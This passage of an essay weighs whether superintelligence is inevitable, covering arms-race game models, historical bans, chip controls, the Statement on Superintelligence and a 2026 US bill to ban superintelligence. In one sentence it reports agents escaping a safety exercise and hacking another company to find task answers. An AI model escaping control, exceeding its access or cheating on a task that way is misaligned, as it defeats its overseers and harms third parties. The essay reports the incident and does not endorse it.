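The remaining 20% includes outcomes other than "never". AGI could be impossible, or a ban or disaster could prevent it, but it could also arrive in 2130, or exist without the panel agreeing that it does. Suppose two experts both give an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. One is certain that it will come eventually, and the other thinks that if it hasn't arrived by 2100, it never will. They would give LEAP the same answer even though they disagree about whether AGI is a matter of when or if.

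The second expert's view would change as the years passed without AGI:

| If AGI hasn't arrived by | Chance it would have arrived by then | Second expert's chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 25% |
| 2050 | 40% | 33% |
| 2065 | 60% | 50% |
| 2100 | 80% | 100% |

If AGI had not arrived by 2065, for example, 60 of every 100 possible futures would be ruled out, and AGI would never come in 20 of the remaining 40. The first expert would say "eventually" in every row. A missed date therefore counts against "when, not if" only for people who already gave "never" some chance, and even for them a single miss changes little. If 2039 passed without AGI, the second expert's chance of "never" would rise by only five percentage points.

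## Could people decide not to build it?

Chalmers thought that if anything prevents superintelligence, it will most likely be people's own motives, not a disaster or a shortage. A choice not to build it would make superintelligence a matter of "if" even though no law of nature forbids it. But the choice would have to last and bind people who disagree with it.

### Rivals, costs and time

Chalmers once discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. On this reasoning, an American AI that surpassed humans would be risky for the United States, but a Chinese one would be far worse. Chalmers thought an arms race might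 follow once governments understood the stakes.

Harris called the situation "winner-take-all", Davey reports, and said that a six-month lead would be worth at least 500,000 years. That figure depends on his assumption that machines think a million times faster than people, which is doubtful, but a much smaller advantage would still worry a defence ministry. Harris also thought that a country might attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence.

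Companies compete too. In March 2023 an open letter called for all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. A draft U.S. Senate (2026) bill on data centres quotes the letter at length.

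A ban would also be hard to maintain indefinitely. As computing gets cheaper, a ban that now has to bind a few companies might later have to bind thousands of small groups, and it would fail if any of them broke it even once. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

### When racing doesn't pay

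Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, which ran the largest surveys of AI researchers, thinks people give up on restraint too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that talk of an arms race assumes the race is worth winning. If the machine would probably kill everyone, including its builders, a selfish government has good reason to stay out of it.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the decision to build depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose two countries could each build an ASI. Each values building a safe one first at 100, nobody building one at 50, the rival building a safe one first at 20, and a disaster at 0. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The chance of disaster is the same whoever builds.

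| Chance of disaster | Rival holds back: build | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival builds: build | Rival builds: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 54 | 18 |
| 30% | 70 | 50 | 42 | 14 |
| 70% | 30 | 50 | 18 | 6 |

At 10%, both countries build, and both prefer this to a world without ASI. At 30%, each still does better by building, whatever the other does, but they end up with 42 each instead of the 50 each would get if neither built. Only an enforceable agreement would help them. The West Point consensus makes the most sense in these two rows.

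At 70%, a country is better off building only if its rival builds. Two countries that trust each other to hold back have no reason to cheat, so they need reassurance more than punishment.

But governments may disagree about how high the risk is. If one believes it is 10%, it will build, and the other then does better by building too, even if it believes the risk is 70%. Grace's argument therefore works only if the leading builders all come to see the danger as high. She thinks persuading them may be easier than people assume. She also points out that slowing AI doesn't require a worldwide ban, because funders, researchers and regulators can each slow it somewhat on their own.

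Rivalry might even hold development back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat, the same danger Harris described, could deter everyone from trying. The threat could also lead to war.

### Does calling it inevitable make it so?

In the 70% row, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this kind of situation. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money. Some critics say "when, not if" is also a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who think somebody will build ASI anyway see no point in holding back, and may see a reason to hurry.

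OpenAI's origins support the charge. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December, and it became a serious competitor to Google.

The atomic bomb is an older example. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the work in New Mexico continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

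One reply is that beliefs matter only where they change what people do. In the first two rows of the table, both countries build ASI regardless of what each expects the other to do, so telling them that it is avoidable would achieve nothing. Predictions can also provoke resistance. Sanders, for example, wants a ban because he takes the industry's forecasts seriously. The charge is fair when a company calls ASI inevitable to excuse its own part in the race, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, since a self-fulfilling prediction still comes true.

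### What people have held back before

Grace lists technologies that people could have pursued much harder than they did, including nuclear power, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. For example, US regulators stopped trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. So a technology's high value doesn't guarantee that somebody will develop it. But people only slowed or neglected most of the technologies she lists, and a ban on ASI would have to do more than that.

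Human cloning is the closest example of a technology that people could probably develop but have left alone. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and there is no credible report that anyone has done it. Editing the genes of embryos has proved harder to prevent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison for three years, but in 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to work on embryo editing.

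Human cloning is a weak comparison for ASI when it comes to incentives. A cloned baby takes decades to grow up and gives nobody a military or commercial lead, so countries lose almost nothing by banning cloning.

Some governments thought biological weapons offered a military advantage. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

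This is the best evidence for the West Point view, since one side held back while the other raced ahead in secret. Yet the programme gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, whereas a superintelligence might give its builder one. On the other hand, a germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a large data centre.

Inspections and control of materials have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make, and inspectors monitor both. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them.

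But this success began after the first bomb existed. It has limited how many countries have nuclear weapons without preventing their invention. A ban on ASI would have to prevent the invention itself, because one uncontrolled superintelligence might do as much harm as many. Nuclear weapons also stay where people put them, which might not be true of a superintelligence.

### Chips as the weak point

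Governments could control advanced AI chips much as they control enriched uranium. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, so a few governments acting together could cut off the supply. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them, so inspectors could find them and count the chips already in use.

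In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls this a "reasonable pause".

RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, wants the United States to keep its options open while nobody knows how AI will develop, and doesn't recommend a ban. Clark (2026) summarises its plan in *Import AI 473*. The plan includes better monitoring of computing power at home and abroad, and technology for checking whether countries keep to any agreements they make. The Soviet case suggests that this technology would matter more than the wording of a treaty.

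Controlling chips works only while advanced AI needs a lot of them. Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, amounts to roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (the leading type in 2023) running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Inspectors would find that many chips hard to miss. If the computing that algorithms need keeps falling by two-thirds each year, about 120 of the same chips would be enough after five years, and they would fit in one room.

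That calculation concerns models like today's, and the first ASI might need vastly more computing power. A shortage of chips would also slow the search for better algorithms, so controls would last longer if they started early.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most widely supported call for restraint is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

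Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 133,000 people have signed and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium early this year.

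Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no time limit, and it puts the burden of proof on the builders. It doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree or how to measure public support. The ban could therefore end within months if a government that wanted to build superintelligence declared both conditions met, or become permanent if a stricter judge was never satisfied.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

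Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and published it three weeks later. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI only until a new federal department writes safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders mentioned a recent incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers for their task.

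A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either one would be illegal:

- Its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or someone could easily modify it so that they do, across "a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It is capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

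The first definition is much looser than Bostrom's. A machine that only *matches* people across a *broad range* of tasks is closer to an AGI, and the summary doesn't specify whether it must match average people or the best. Some of today's models could arguably qualify. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the bill, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which would be a stricter requirement. The second definition covers a machine that is dangerous but not good at everything.

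The bill would also ban systems on the way to superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Another is the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

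Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. If so, the criticism is correct. A court might read the bill more narrowly, since AI still automates only parts of the research. But METR found that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, so it is hard to argue that no existing system "greatly" accelerates the work.

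The sponsors can reply that a ban must apply before superintelligence exists, so it has to cover less capable systems, and that they want to pause advanced AI anyway. This is a better defense of banning new models than of banning existing ones, because a pause would leave existing systems running, whereas the precursor rule makes it a crime to possess them. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison and the "corporate death penalty", and according to Reason they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A clearer threshold, such as a measured rate of acceleration, would serve the sponsors' purpose and leave less doubt about what is legal.

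Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The full bill mentions that term once and never defines it, so the narrower bill would need to add a definition. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has already proposed a milder bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and set out options for preventing or managing superintelligence.

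In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Fortune considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) describes strong AI legislation as much more likely now, though it would still need President Trump's signature, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. An American law also wouldn't answer the West Point objection unless other countries joined, so the bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

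### The courts and the public

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A victory would restrain five of the leading developers but not their foreign rivals.

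Public opinion leans towards restraint, at least in the United States. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI, similar to the oversight of medicines. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so its figures deserve some caution, but an independent poll had a similar result. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought so, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Neither result shows that most people want superintelligence never to be built, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want it to arrive later.

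### Delay or permanent prevention

Many supporters of restraint ask only for more time. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the Sanders bill, said in a statement quoted by Fortune that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and that governments might soon lose the chance to act. A pause would give researchers more time to learn how to control superintelligent machines.

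Biologists set a good precedent for a pause in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety rules, and resumed work. The pause succeeded, but it did not prevent the technology from being developed.

People could make "when, not if" false only by refusing to build ASI for as long as anyone was able to. If a treaty postponed ASI from 2035 to 2085, ASI would still arrive well within the centuries that Chalmers allowed.

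The historical evidence is almost entirely about delay. Controls on nuclear weapons have lasted about eighty years in one form or another, the biological weapons treaty just over fifty, and the refusal to clone people about thirty. These cases show that people can hold back a useful or powerful technology for decades, even with imperfect enforcement, but not that they could do so for a thousand years.

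A ban on superintelligence could last forever if its risk of collapse kept falling fast enough. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the ban would have about an 82% chance of never collapsing, whereas a steady 1% risk would almost certainly end it eventually. The risk might fall if refusal became a habit, as it has with cloning, or if inspectors got better at their work. Cheaper computing would raise it.
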